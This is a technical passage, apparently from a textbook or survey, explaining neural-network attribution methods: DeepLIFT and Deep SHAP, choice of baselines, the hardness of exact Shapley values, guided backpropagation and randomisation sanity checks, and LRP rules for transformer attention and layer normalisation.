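A good argument for the wide definition is that it led to a useful method. Lundberg and Lee observed in 2016 that DeepLIFT's attributions are exact Shapley values for a linearised version of the network. Rescale in effect replaces each activation function with a straight line through its values at the baseline and the input. For the minimum network, this turns ReLU(x₁) into x₁ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) into x₁ − x₂. The linearised network is x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) = x₂, and its Shapley values are indeed (0, 2). For the threshold neuron, the line has slope 2/3 and the linearised model is 2/3 × (x₁ + x₂).

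On this view, DeepLIFT differs from Shapley values only in its choice of linearisation. Lundberg and Lee called DeepLIFT's choices intuitive but arbitrary. Since DeepLIFT already had the additive form and local accuracy, they used their uniqueness theorem as a guide and developed **Deep SHAP**, which linearises each component so that it reproduces that component's own Shapley values.

Deep SHAP treats a network as a chain of small components and proceeds as follows:

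1. Compute the exact Shapley values of each component's inputs.
2. Divide each Shapley value by the change in that input from its baseline value. The result is a multiplier.
3. Chain the multipliers backward with DeepLIFT's rule.
4. Multiply each original input's total multiplier by the input's change.

In symbols, if a component f has inputs yᵢ with baseline values y′ᵢ, its multipliers are

m(yᵢ → f) = φᵢ(f, y) / (yᵢ − y′ᵢ).

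The Shapley values are easy to calculate for some components. In a weighted sum, each input gets its weight times its change. An activation function has only one input, so that input gets the entire change in output. For these two kinds of component, Deep SHAP is the same as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule.

Deep SHAP's multipliers differ from the slope for max pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of several values. In Lundberg and Lee's user study, three men with scores of 5, 4 and 0 shared a profit of $5, which was set by the highest score. The slope gives all the credit to the highest score, because small changes in the others have no effect. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, so Deep SHAP uses multipliers of 3/5 and 2/4 for the first two. Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm that finds the Shapley values of a maximum of M inputs in about M² steps, while the general formula needs about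 M × 2^M.

The same idea corrects the attributions for Ancona and colleagues' product. Both factors rise from 0 to 2, and the product stays at 0 if only one rises, so each factor has a Shapley value of 2 and a multiplier of 2/2 = 1. The attributions become 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for x₂. They sum to 4 and equal the Shapley values of the whole function.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether approximating Shapley values more closely helps in practice. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and tried to change its answer from 8 to 3 by masking the 20% of pixels that each method selected. Over 20 random images, they compared the original DeepLIFT, a newer version revised to match Shapley values better, Kernel SHAP and LIME, with 50,000 samples for each of the last two. From the change in the network's log odds, they concluded that methods with better estimates of Shapley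 values did better. The test suits Shapley values because it masks pixels, and Shapley values describe what happens when features are missing. It is still fair evidence for the revised DeepLIFT if the goal is to explain how masking affects the network's output.

### Averaging over baselines

The original Deep SHAP used one baseline, the average input in the data. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) shows that this was a mistake for non-linear models. To get Shapley values relative to a set of baselines, one must explain the prediction against each baseline separately and average the attributions. The proof only swaps the order of two averages, one over baselines and one over feature orderings.

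The threshold neuron shows the difference. Suppose the data contain (0, 0) and (0, 2) equally often, and the input is (1, 2) as before:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| (0, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) |
| The mean input, (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |

The attributions against the mean input sum to 2, but the prediction is 1.5 above the average output, because the output at the mean input is lower than the average output. For a linear model, the two numbers would be equal.

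Others had already averaged over baselines without this justification. Shrikumar and colleagues, for example, had explained each DNA sequence using several shuffled copies of it as baselines. The theorem applies to exact Shapley values, so averaging corrects the choice of baseline but does not correct any error in the individual attributions. For the two baselines, Rescale gives attributions of (2/3, 4/3) and (1, 0), which average to (0.83, 0.67).

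Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, illustrate the effect of the baseline using a classifier of small colour photographs with a test accuracy of 75.56%. They explained its predictions for pictures of a dark aeroplane, a dark horse and a dark ostrich. The dark pixels received very little attribution against an all-black baseline, but a large share against 1,000 random training images. A black pixel gets no attribution against a black baseline because its multiplier is applied to a difference of zero. Three hand-picked images can't show that the attributions from the random-image baseline are correct.

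The set of baselines also determines what the attributions explain. The same paper explains a network that predicts death within fifteen years from health data. With 1,000 people from the general population as baselines, an older man's age and sex accounted for most of his predicted risk. With 1,000 men over 60 as baselines, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. A doctor would probably find the second comparison more useful.

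One proposal is to cluster people by age and sex and use the cluster closest to the patient as the baseline. In a removal test on 1,137 older men, attributions with matching baselines did much better than those with general baselines. But the test replaced the removed features with the average of the same group of older men, so it measured their effect relative to that group, which is what attributions with matching baselines already estimate.

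### One approximation behind both DeepLIFT rules

Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that Rescale and RevealCancel are versions of one approximation, and their 2021 paper named it the k-partition approximation. For each neuron, it works like this:

1. Divide the neuron's inputs into k groups.
2. Compute the exact Shapley value of each group, treating the group as a single player.
3. Share each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions to the neuron's sum.

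Rescale puts all contributions in one group, while RevealCancel separates positive and negative contributions into two. If each group has only one member, step 3 changes nothing and the neuron's attributions are exact. RevealCancel therefore succeeds on h₂, where x₁ and x₂ are in different groups, and fails on the threshold neuron, where they share a group.

The dividing line can be a value other than 0. The threshold neuron's inputs contribute 1 and 2, so splitting at 1.5 would separate them and give (0.5, 1.5). Chen and colleagues tested a modified RevealCancel rule on the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), using a zero baseline and 100 input vectors with values from −1,000 to 1,000. The modified rule came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. The test covered a single neuron with four inputs, and they acknowledge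 that RevealCancel needs more testing.

Using more groups reduces the error within a neuron, but the computation grows exponentially with k. With one group per input, the approximation becomes the full Shapley calculation for that neuron.

### Passing credit through a series of models

Nothing in the chain rule requires the components to be neurons. They can be entire models, as when a bank feeds an outside company's credit score into its own model of loan risk. Chen and colleagues call the extension the **generalised rescale rule**. For an original feature i and intermediate scores j,

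credit of i = Σⱼ (credit of j / change in j) × (share of i in the change in j).

Suppose the fraud score is 0.2 above its baseline value and its attribution in the bank's model is 0.1. The attribution per unit of change in the fraud score is then 0.5. If one feature of the fraud model accounts for 0.15 of the rise and another for 0.05, their attributions in the final explanation are 0.075 and 0.025.

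The rule works with any attribution method that satisfies completeness at its own step, and the final attributions are then complete too. As with DeepLIFT, this is because the shares in each score add up to the change in that score, which cancels the denominator. Chen and colleagues use Rescale for networks, TreeSHAP for decision trees and exact Shapley values for linear models. If every model in the series is linear, the result is exact.

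The generalised rule was tested on home-equity loan data with 22 features. A tree-based fraud model and a neural network for credit scoring fed into a bank's tree-based model. Kernel SHAP and LIME need to run the whole series, so one institution would need access to all three models. With the generalised rule, each company can explain its own model and send the bank only the attributions, as long as they all use the same baselines. The combined explanation showed that the fraud score depended heavily on how long ago the applicant's oldest account was opened, which an explanation of the bank's model alone could not show.

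The researchers explained predictions for 1,000 applicants using 100 baselines, then removed the five features with the largest attributions. Deep SHAP was competitive with Kernel SHAP and another Shapley sampling method in this test, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster. It was also about ten times faster than LIME, which did much worse in the test.

A second experiment used a neural network to extract features from handwritten digits and a tree model to recognise zeros, with a test accuracy of 99.8%. Deep SHAP was about ten times faster than Kernel SHAP and LIME, which used 100,000 samples each, and did better than both when the researchers removed the top 10% of pixels. Sampling error may account for part of its lead over Kernel SHAP, which estimates the same Shapley values. Deep SHAP also did slightly better on a simulated dataset with 60 features, and Chen and colleagues suspected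 that noise in the sampled estimates was the reason.

The method can also explain a model's error by treating the loss as one more step in the series. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on data from 1999 to 2008, then changed people's weights from kilograms to pounds in part of the later data. The fault was barely visible in attributions of the model's output, but attributions of the loss showed it for people who had died, whose cases the model now got wrong. It was not clearly visible for the survivors.

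### Exact parts, inexact whole

Deep SHAP computes exact Shapley values for every component, but it still gives (0, 2) for the minimum network if the components are weighted sums and ReLUs. The error comes from chaining the components' values together. Inside h₂, the subtraction x₁ − x₂ is linear, with exact Shapley values of 3 and −2 that sum to 1. The ReLU has one input, which gets exactly 1. Chaining the two gives 3 and −2 for h₂. But the exact Shapley values of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) are 2 and −1, because the ReLU removes the effect of x₂ when x₁ is absent. Chaining misses this because the subtraction's values are computed without the ReLU, and the ReLU's value is computed from the total alone.

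Treating each complete neuron as a component fixes this network. It doesn't fix every network. For non-negative inputs, the threshold neuron computes the same function as

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1).

The inner neuron's exact Shapley values are 1 and 2. The outer neuron has a single input, which rises by 3 and raises the output by 2, so its multiplier is exactly 2/3. Multiplying the inner values by 2/3 gives attributions of (2/3, 4/3). The single-neuron version gives (0.5, 1.5). Both versions compute each neuron's attributions exactly, but only the single-neuron version gives the Shapley values of the function.

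The two wirings also confirm that solving neurons exactly does not guarantee implementation invariance, and Chen and colleagues admit that Deep SHAP lacks this guarantee. They recommend the method for debugging and for finding leads for further study, but suggest interpretable models or a full Shapley calculation when the stakes are high.

### Why no backward pass can always be exact

One might hope for a cleverer backward rule that always gives the exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee say only that exact computation is challenging, and put the cost of an exact regression at around 2^M + M³ steps. A small network shows that the difficulty is not just a weakness of current algorithms. Let every feature be 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and let the first M − 1 features have positive whole-number weights wᵢ. The last feature has weight 1. The network is

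f = ReLU(s − T) − ReLU(s − T − 1),

where s is the weighted sum of the features and T is a positive whole number. The output is 0 if s is at most T and 1 if s is larger.

Adding the last feature raises s by 1, which changes the output only if s was exactly T before. So the last feature's Shapley value is positive if some subset of the other weights sums to exactly T, and 0 if none does. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method for computing exact Shapley values in ReLU networks, even those with only two ReLUs and a single baseline, would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

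With weights 2, 4 and 6, no subset sums to T = 5, so the last feature's Shapley value is 0. For T = 6, two subsets sum to T, and the value is 1/6. Rescale gives the feature 1/13 in both cases, and so does RevealCancel, because all the contributions are positive. One backward pass compares the network's state at the input with its state at the baseline, and neither state contains information about which subsets reach the threshold.

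The result applies only to computing exact values in the worst case. If the weights are small, a table of reachable totals solves the problem quickly, and the Shapley values of a maximum are easy to compute even with many inputs. Shapley values can also be estimated by sampling random feature orders. For outputs between 0 and 1, the number of orders needed to estimate one feature's value to within 0.01 with high probability does not depend on the number of features. But sampling can't reliably distinguish a very small Shapley value from 0, and each sampled order requires running the network on masked inputs.

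## Guided backpropagation and tests with randomised weights

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can give attributions that differ from the exact Shapley values, but on the two small models their attributions still sum to the change in output. Researchers designed the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation to produce clear pictures of what a network responds to, not attributions that sum to a particular total. These pictures depend much less on the network than they appear to.

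### Three ways back through a ReLU

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in an image had activated a chosen neuron in a middle layer. The method sets every other activation in that layer to zero and sends the remaining one back to the pixels through the same filters in reverse. At each ReLU, it also applies a ReLU to the backward signal. The reasoning is that ReLU outputs are never negative, so their reconstruction should not be either.

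This procedure matches the gradient everywhere except at the ReLUs, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) pointed out. The gradient lets a signal through if the neuron's sum was positive on the forward pass, and the deconvnet lets it through if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both. If z is the neuron's sum and R is the signal that arrives from the layer above, the ReLU passes on:

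gradient: R if z > 0, otherwise 0
deconvnet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
guided backpropagation: R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

The extra condition in guided backpropagation is meant to block neurons that lower the activation being explained.

In the minimum network at (3, 2), a signal of 1 at the output reaches h₁ as 1 and h₂ as −1. Both neurons are active, so the plain gradient keeps both signals and is 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁ and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for x₂. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both discard the −1, so only the signal from h₁ reaches the inputs, and the result is (1, 0).

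The gradient (0, 1) correctly describes how the output changes near the input. The other two methods give the opposite answer because x₂ affects the output only through the subtraction that they discard.

These numbers are slopes or altered slopes, not shares of the output. The network outputs 2, but the guided backpropagation values, (1, 0), sum to 1. Multiplying them by the input values gives (3, 0), which sums to 3 rather than 2.

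Definition 1 allows any coefficients, so we can still put (1, 0) into it. With φ₀ = 0, the surrogate is z′₁. It gives 1 for the full input, where the network gives 2, and 1 for x₁ alone, where the network gives 0. Raising φ₀ to 1 corrects the full input but makes the surrogate wrong at the baseline. LIME's surrogate also has errors, but they are the smallest possible for the weights LIME gives to the masks. Guided backpropagation specifies neither a φ₀ nor an error to minimise, so the formula has the additive form but does not approximate the network at the input or at any other stated target.

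The attributions can also sum to the output by accident. For the threshold neuron at (1, 2), all three methods give (1, 1), which sums to the output of 2. At (2, 2) the output is 3, but they still give (1, 1).

### Why the maps look like the image

On photographs, the plain gradient usually looks like noise, while guided backpropagation gives a clean picture in which people can recognise the object. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that the clean picture is largely a copy of the input.

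The analysis begins with an untrained convolutional network, in which random filters slide over the image and each sees one small patch at a time. As a simple example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two give a positive weighted sum on this patch, so only they are active. Their average is (1, 0), the same as the patch.

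Guided backpropagation keeps only active filters and only positive signals, so the remaining filters add up, on average, to a copy of the patch. The plain gradient also keeps only active filters, but it multiplies them by random weights of both signs, which cancel on average and leave noise. The deconvnet keeps positive signals but includes inactive filters, and because all four filters average to (0, 0), only noise remains.

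Nie and colleagues prove that with enough random filters, the guided backpropagation map approximates the input image whichever class it is meant to explain. Fewer filters are needed when they are small. About a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every neuron sees the whole image, even 70,000 hidden neurons reproduced the image less well than 64 filters in a convolutional network. Adding max pooling makes the deconvnet copy the image too, because the largest value in a pooling window usually comes from an active neuron.

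Training changes which patches survive, because filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly detect edges. Patches without edges tend to drop out, and the map becomes a partial copy of the image. The argument for trained networks relies on approximations, but experiments on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, support it. The researchers compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 photographs. The gradient maps differed far more than the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed.

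### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into three tests:

- Cascading randomisation: replace the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compare the map with the original after each step.
- Independent randomisation: replace the weights of one layer at a time and leave the others as trained.
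- Label randomisation: train the same architecture on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right, which it can do only by memorising them, and compare its maps with those of the properly trained network.

The tests used Inception v3 for photographs and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps by the rank correlation between pixels, with and without signs, and by two kinds of visual similarity.

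The plain gradient passed the tests, as did GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and guided backpropagation together. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps from guided backpropagation closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

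Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients gave intermediate results. With Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began when they were kept. Multiplying by the input explains the difference. In an image of a digit, a black background pixel has the value 0 and gets an attribution of 0 whatever its slope, so the digit's shape survives even if the slopes are random. Discarding the signs before plotting the map therefore removes most of the evidence that the network has changed.

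The original results made guided backpropagation look somewhat worse than it is. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the earlier code that kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. In their own run, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer, which decides between classes.

Methods that don't modify the gradient generally do better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that these methods and DeepLIFT are sensitive to random weights. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that removal-based methods also reliably pass. This is expected, because they use only the network's outputs, which change when the weights are randomised.

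### A product of matrices that loses information

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in many backward methods that earlier tests had not covered, including versions of LRP. They also proved why it happens for one family of rules.

Under LRP's positive-only rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix whose entries are never negative. Suppose every layer has the matrix

0.7  0.4
0.3  0.6

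where the first column says how the first neuron divides its relevance between two neurons below, and the second column does the same for the second neuron. We can start with all the relevance in one neuron or all in the other and see how much difference it makes further down:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts in the first neuron | All relevance starts in the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
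| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the starting point hardly affects the map because the product of the matrices is approaching rank one, so its columns are nearly parallel. The later layers can then change only the map's scale or sign, and normalising the map for display removes differences in scale.

The theorem covers any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided that the limit has no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. The columns of the first matrix form a cone, and each further multiplication produces columns inside the previous cone. Convolutional layers can violate the orthogonality condition, because filters at different locations have orthogonal columns if they do not overlap. The convergence then happens separately at each location.

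Each column in the example sums to 1, so every layer conserves relevance exactly. In a network without biases, the final attributions would also sum to the full change in output from a zero baseline. Both rows of numbers after five layers therefore satisfy completeness, yet they are nearly the same for two opposite decisions at the top. Completeness constrains only the total, so satisfying it doesn't show that the division among the inputs depends on the whole model.

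Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. Besides randomising weights, they replaced the backward signal at a late layer with two random vectors and used cosine similarity to measure whether the two had aligned by the early layers. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Method | Did later layers lose their influence? | Explanation |
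|---|---|---|
| Positive-only LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Yes | Non-negative matrices |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 (β = −1 in the original notation) | Yes | Shown by experiment only |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal in noisy data | Yes | Partly theory, partly experiment |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation, RectGrad | Yes | They discard part of the backward signal |
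| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative contributions mix |
| Basic LRP rule | No | Equals Gradient × Input on ReLU networks |

DeepLIFT was the only modified backward method to pass, not counting the basic LRP rule, which Sixt and colleagues class as a gradient method. To test their explanation, they stopped DeepLIFT's positive and negative contributions from affecting each other, and the altered version converged like the methods that had failed. The αβ rule stops converging if α is large enough, but its maps are then rather noisy.

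The problem also appears without randomised weights. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Most photographs in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object, which helps explain why the fault went unnoticed. Many LRP users mix rules, but this only partly fixes the problem. With the basic rule in the final dense layers of VGG-16 and the αβ rule below them, the later layers could make whole regions brighter or darker but couldn't change the details within a region.

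### Is the randomisation test fair?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers rely too heavily on these tests. Several of the group also co-wrote the original LRP paper, so they have a stake in the question, but readers can check their arguments independently.

One experiment, using three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs, blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, nearly the reverse of the order in the randomisation tests.

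Noise is one reason a method can do well on these tests. The usual similarity score is lowest when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that drew a new random map each time would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may explain some of their success.

Randomising the top of a network also leaves much of it in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron when the weights are random. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input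 past it unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar too.

Another good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change is that the same maps can look unchanged by one similarity measure and substantially changed by another. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, which applies LRP after writing the network as a difference of two convex functions. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the rank correlation with the original maps was about 1.00, but the structural similarity score was only about 0.45 to 0.56.

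As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, the blurring test has a weakness too, because it feeds the network images unlike those it was trained on. It may also reward a map that marks the main object without distinguishing between classes. If a photograph contains only a cat, blurring the cat will lower the score for "cat", even if the method would have drawn the same map for "dog".

### Comparing paths instead of maps

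*Playing the Network Backward* offers another way to run the test. Its two-player game for the αβ rule has a simpler counterpart for gradients, in which a negative weight again passes the turn to the opponent. An input's gradient is the total weight of the paths that arrive on the first player's turn minus the total for the opponent's. The minimum network has three paths at (3, 2):

- output → h₁ → x₁ has no negative weights and counts as +1.
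- output → h₂ → x₁ has one and counts as −1.
- output → h₂ → x₂ has two and counts as +1.

The totals are (0, 1), which is the plain gradient. The total for x₁ is 0 because two paths cancel, which is how very different backward calculations can produce the same map.

The proposal is therefore to compare the probabilities of the paths. If P_A and P_B are the probabilities of a path in networks A and B, the Hellinger distance is

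H = √(1 − Σ √(P_A × P_B)),

where the sum runs over all paths. It is 0 if every path has the same probability in both networks and 1 if they have no path in common. Under cascading randomisation, H rose sharply at the first randomised layer and stayed near the level for a completely random network. The maps kept some of their structure. On VGG-16, LRP's ε rule still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the original map after full randomisation. Across images, H and the similarity of the maps were almost unrelated, with correlations no stronger than 0.19.

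So the weights do affect the backward calculation, but that information is lost when the paths are added up into a map. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't make the maps more reliable. The test on path probabilities is also fairly easy to pass, because the probabilities are computed from the weights and will almost always change with them. H can be nonzero even for networks that compute the same function. For example, the two wirings of the minimum network have no complete path in common at (3, 2), so H is 1, although their outputs and gradients are identical.

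Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights and behaviour should change its explanation, and they would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no test. Their objections apply to using it to rank the methods that pass. They don't affect the rank-one theorem, which follows from the backward rule and doesn't use a similarity score. Someone who wants to know why a network answered "cat" rather than "dog" can also avoid the dispute by keeping the trained weights and computing the map for both classes. If the two maps are the same, the method can't explain the choice between them.

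## Backward attribution in transformers

Most of the randomisation tests used convolutional networks, but language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers. Two steps in a transformer, attention and layer normalisation, are neither fixed-weight sums nor ReLUs. Gradient × Input loses or creates relevance at both, so researchers had to write new backward rules for them.

### Attention and layer normalisation

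A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector of numbers, its embedding. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each embedding. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token i, which gives an attention score sᵢ. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

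aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)
output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a stable range. It subtracts the mean from each number in a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the numbers by ten multiplies the top and the bottom by ten, so the result hardly changes.

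### Why the attributions no longer add up

By Euler's theorem, Gradient × Input attributions sum to the output in networks where f(αx) = αf(x). Layer normalisation instead has f(αx) = f(x), if we ignore ε. Differentiating both sides of this equation with respect to α at α = 1 gives the sum of the attributions on the left and 0 on the right, whatever the output is.

For example, the vector (4, 2, 0) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so it normalises to (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the output is the first normalised value, 1.22, Gradient × Input gives attributions of (0.41, −0.41, 0), which sum to 0 rather than 1.22. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove that layer normalisation passes on only the fraction ε / (variance + ε) of the relevance it receives.

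Attention often has the opposite problem. Tokens affect the output through both the values and the attention weights, and Gradient × Input counts both effects in full. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and −1, and their scores are these values times a query of 1. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76. The attributions of the two tokens and the query sum to 1.60, more than twice the output. Under a simplifying assumption, Ali and colleagues show that the error depends on the covariance between the scores and the values, which is rarely zero because both come from the same tokens.

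These errors are large in trained models. On a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, the Gradient × Input totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were meant to explain.

### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

Ali and colleagues propose fixing this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights, and layer normalisation becomes subtraction of the mean followed by multiplication by a constant. Both operations are linear, so LRP's basic rule conserves relevance through them. In code, this means marking these quantities as constants and running ordinary Gradient × Input. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

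In the normalisation example, CP-LRP gives (1.63, −0.41, 0), which sums to the output of 1.22. In the attention example, it gives 0.88 and −0.12, which sum to 0.76. The query gets zero because it affects only the attention weights.

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets. For text, they replaced every word with a placeholder and then restored the words in order of attribution. They measured how quickly the probability of the correct class recovered, with higher scores for faster recovery.

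| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Attention fixed | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation fixed | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from layer normalisation. Fixing attention alone made the result for film reviews slightly worse.

### A linear model that nobody fitted

When the attention weights are held fixed, the attention step is linear in the values, so its output is an exact sum of one term per token. We can write this sum in the form of Lundberg and Lee's Definition 1, with a coefficient for each token. LIME fits its linear model to the original model's outputs on masked inputs, whereas CP-LRP gets a linear model by freezing parts of the network during a single run.

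If two tokens have equal attention weights and values of 4 and 2, the output is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and their shares are 2 and 1. If we remove the first token, the second gets an attention weight of 1, so the output falls by 1 to 2. If we remove the second token instead, the output rises by 1 to 4, even though that token's share was positive.

Both results are correct, but they describe different networks. In the frozen network, a removed token's attention weight goes unused, so removing the second token lowers the output by 1. In the real network, the second token's attention weight goes to the first token, which has a larger value. The table also includes the Shapley values, with the output for no tokens set to 0.

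| Tokens present | Real attention step | Frozen step, 2z′₁ + z′₂ | Shapley surrogate, 2.5z′₁ + 0.5z′₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First only | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second only | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley kernel gives each single-token mask a weight of ½. With these weights, the frozen step has a squared error of 2.5, compared with 2.25 for the Shapley surrogate. The frozen model is therefore close to the best fit here, even though it was not fitted. Even the best fit gives the second token a positive number, because that token contributes 2 on its own and −1 when added to the first.

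Freezing which neurons are active in a ReLU network keeps its gradients correct, because small changes to the input usually don't switch any neuron on or off. Attention weights do change with small changes to the input, so a transformer with frozen attention weights gives the right output at the original input but can have the wrong gradients there.

### AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax

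CP-LRP can't explain why one token attended to another, since queries and keys get no relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to cover this part of the calculation as well. AttnLRP uses three rules:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Product, c = a × b | R(a) = R(b) = ½R(c) |
| Softmax, from scores s to weights a | R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ × Σₖ R(aₖ)) |
| Layer normalisation, from x to y | R(xᵢ) = R(yᵢ) |

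The product rule applies where attention weights multiply values and where queries multiply keys. In a sum of products, each product first gets relevance in proportion to its size. Its two factors then split that relevance equally, so the rule doesn't count the product twice. With a zero baseline, these halves are the factors' Shapley values, as in Deep SHAP.

For layer normalisation, AttnLRP gives each number the relevance of its normalised version, so the vector (4, 2, 0) gets (1.22, 0, 0). CP-LRP gave −0.41 to the second number because raising it raises the mean and so lowers the first normalised number, an effect that AttnLRP's rule leaves out.

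*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax rule is Gradient × Input applied to the softmax step. The rule does not conserve relevance. In the two-token example, the output has relevance 3. The values receive 1 and 0.5, and so do the attention weights. If both attention scores are 1, the softmax rule gives them 0.25 and −0.25, which sum to 0, although 1.5 units reached the attention weights.

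Arras and colleagues defend the loss of relevance by comparing it to the relevance that a bias absorbs. A softmax outputs positive weights even when every score is 0, so part of its output does not come from the scores. This defence doesn't explain why adding the same constant to every score can change the scores' relevance when it doesn't change the softmax's output. In the example, changing both scores from 1 to −1 leaves the attention weights and the output the same, but the relevance of the scores changes sign to −0.25 and 0.25.

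The product rule has a problem of its own, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show using y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where y is 24:

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The rule is exact for each product but not for the chain of products, and Deep SHAP fails in the same way. This matters for attention because some transformers leave out the softmax, which lets one multiply the queries, keys and values in either order. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and trained them on small images of digits. Their outputs were identical, but the correlation between their AttnLRP attributions was only 0.79.

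### Does it help to go through the softmax?

Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP better than CP-LRP. In a later comparison, You and colleagues tested both methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model, using two datasets of film reviews. They measured how well each method's scores correlate with leave-one-out, the change in output when a single token is hidden from attention, as in the two-token example. They also removed tokens one after another, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and took the difference between the two results.

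| Method | Leave-one-out correlation, SST | Leave-one-out correlation, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

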